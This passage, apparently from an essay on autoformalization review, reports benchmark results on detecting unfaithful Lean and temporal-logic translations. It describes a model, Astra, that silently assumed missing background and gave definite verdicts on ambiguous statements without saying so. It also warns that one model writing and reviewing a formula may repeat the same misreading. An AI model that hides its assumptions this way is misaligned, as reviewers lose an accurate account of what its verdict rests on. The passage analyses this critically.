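Mohammad and Sheikh report a worse result for model judges, which caught 63.3% of the drifted statements in their benchmark. Their own method caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A model writes statements that should follow from the English theorem and others that shouldn't, then translates them into Lean, and a prover tests which ones follow from the candidate. Their odd result for type checking makes me cautious about all of these numbers. The method can catch an error in a formula if the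 test statements don't share it. But a model also writes and translates those statements, so the same misreading of the theorem can end up in both. Mohammad and Sheikh also describe one kind of error that their tests can't detect, in which a formula follows a different convention from the English but every test gives the same answer.

Ambiguity is the hardest case for a reviewer. The 93.1% comes from statements that Feng and colleagues supplied with the definitions and assumptions that fix their meaning. They also built 85 items in which they withheld this background, so that the statement could be faithful or unfaithful depending on how one reads it. Astra gave the correct response, that the question is undecidable, 28.2% of the time. It called the statement unfaithful 46.3% of the time and faithful 25.5% of the time.

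Astra could handle the mathematics. When Feng and colleagues supplied background that made a statement faithful, and then background that made it unfaithful, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. For 52 of the 85 items, it judged both versions correctly every time, yet still gave a definite verdict in all three attempts without either background. It assumed the missing background and didn't report doing so.

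These were mathematical statements, but the alarm requirement has the same gap. A reviewer who knows that the reset is a button the guard may never press can reject U, and one who knows that the guard has a duty to press it can reject W. Without either fact, a model will probably approve whichever formula it usually writes, and if it also wrote the formula under review, the two are likely to match. The missing fact has to come from a person or a document, as it did when people revised ARc's refund policy, or when ConformalNL2LTL asked its user to choose between symbols.
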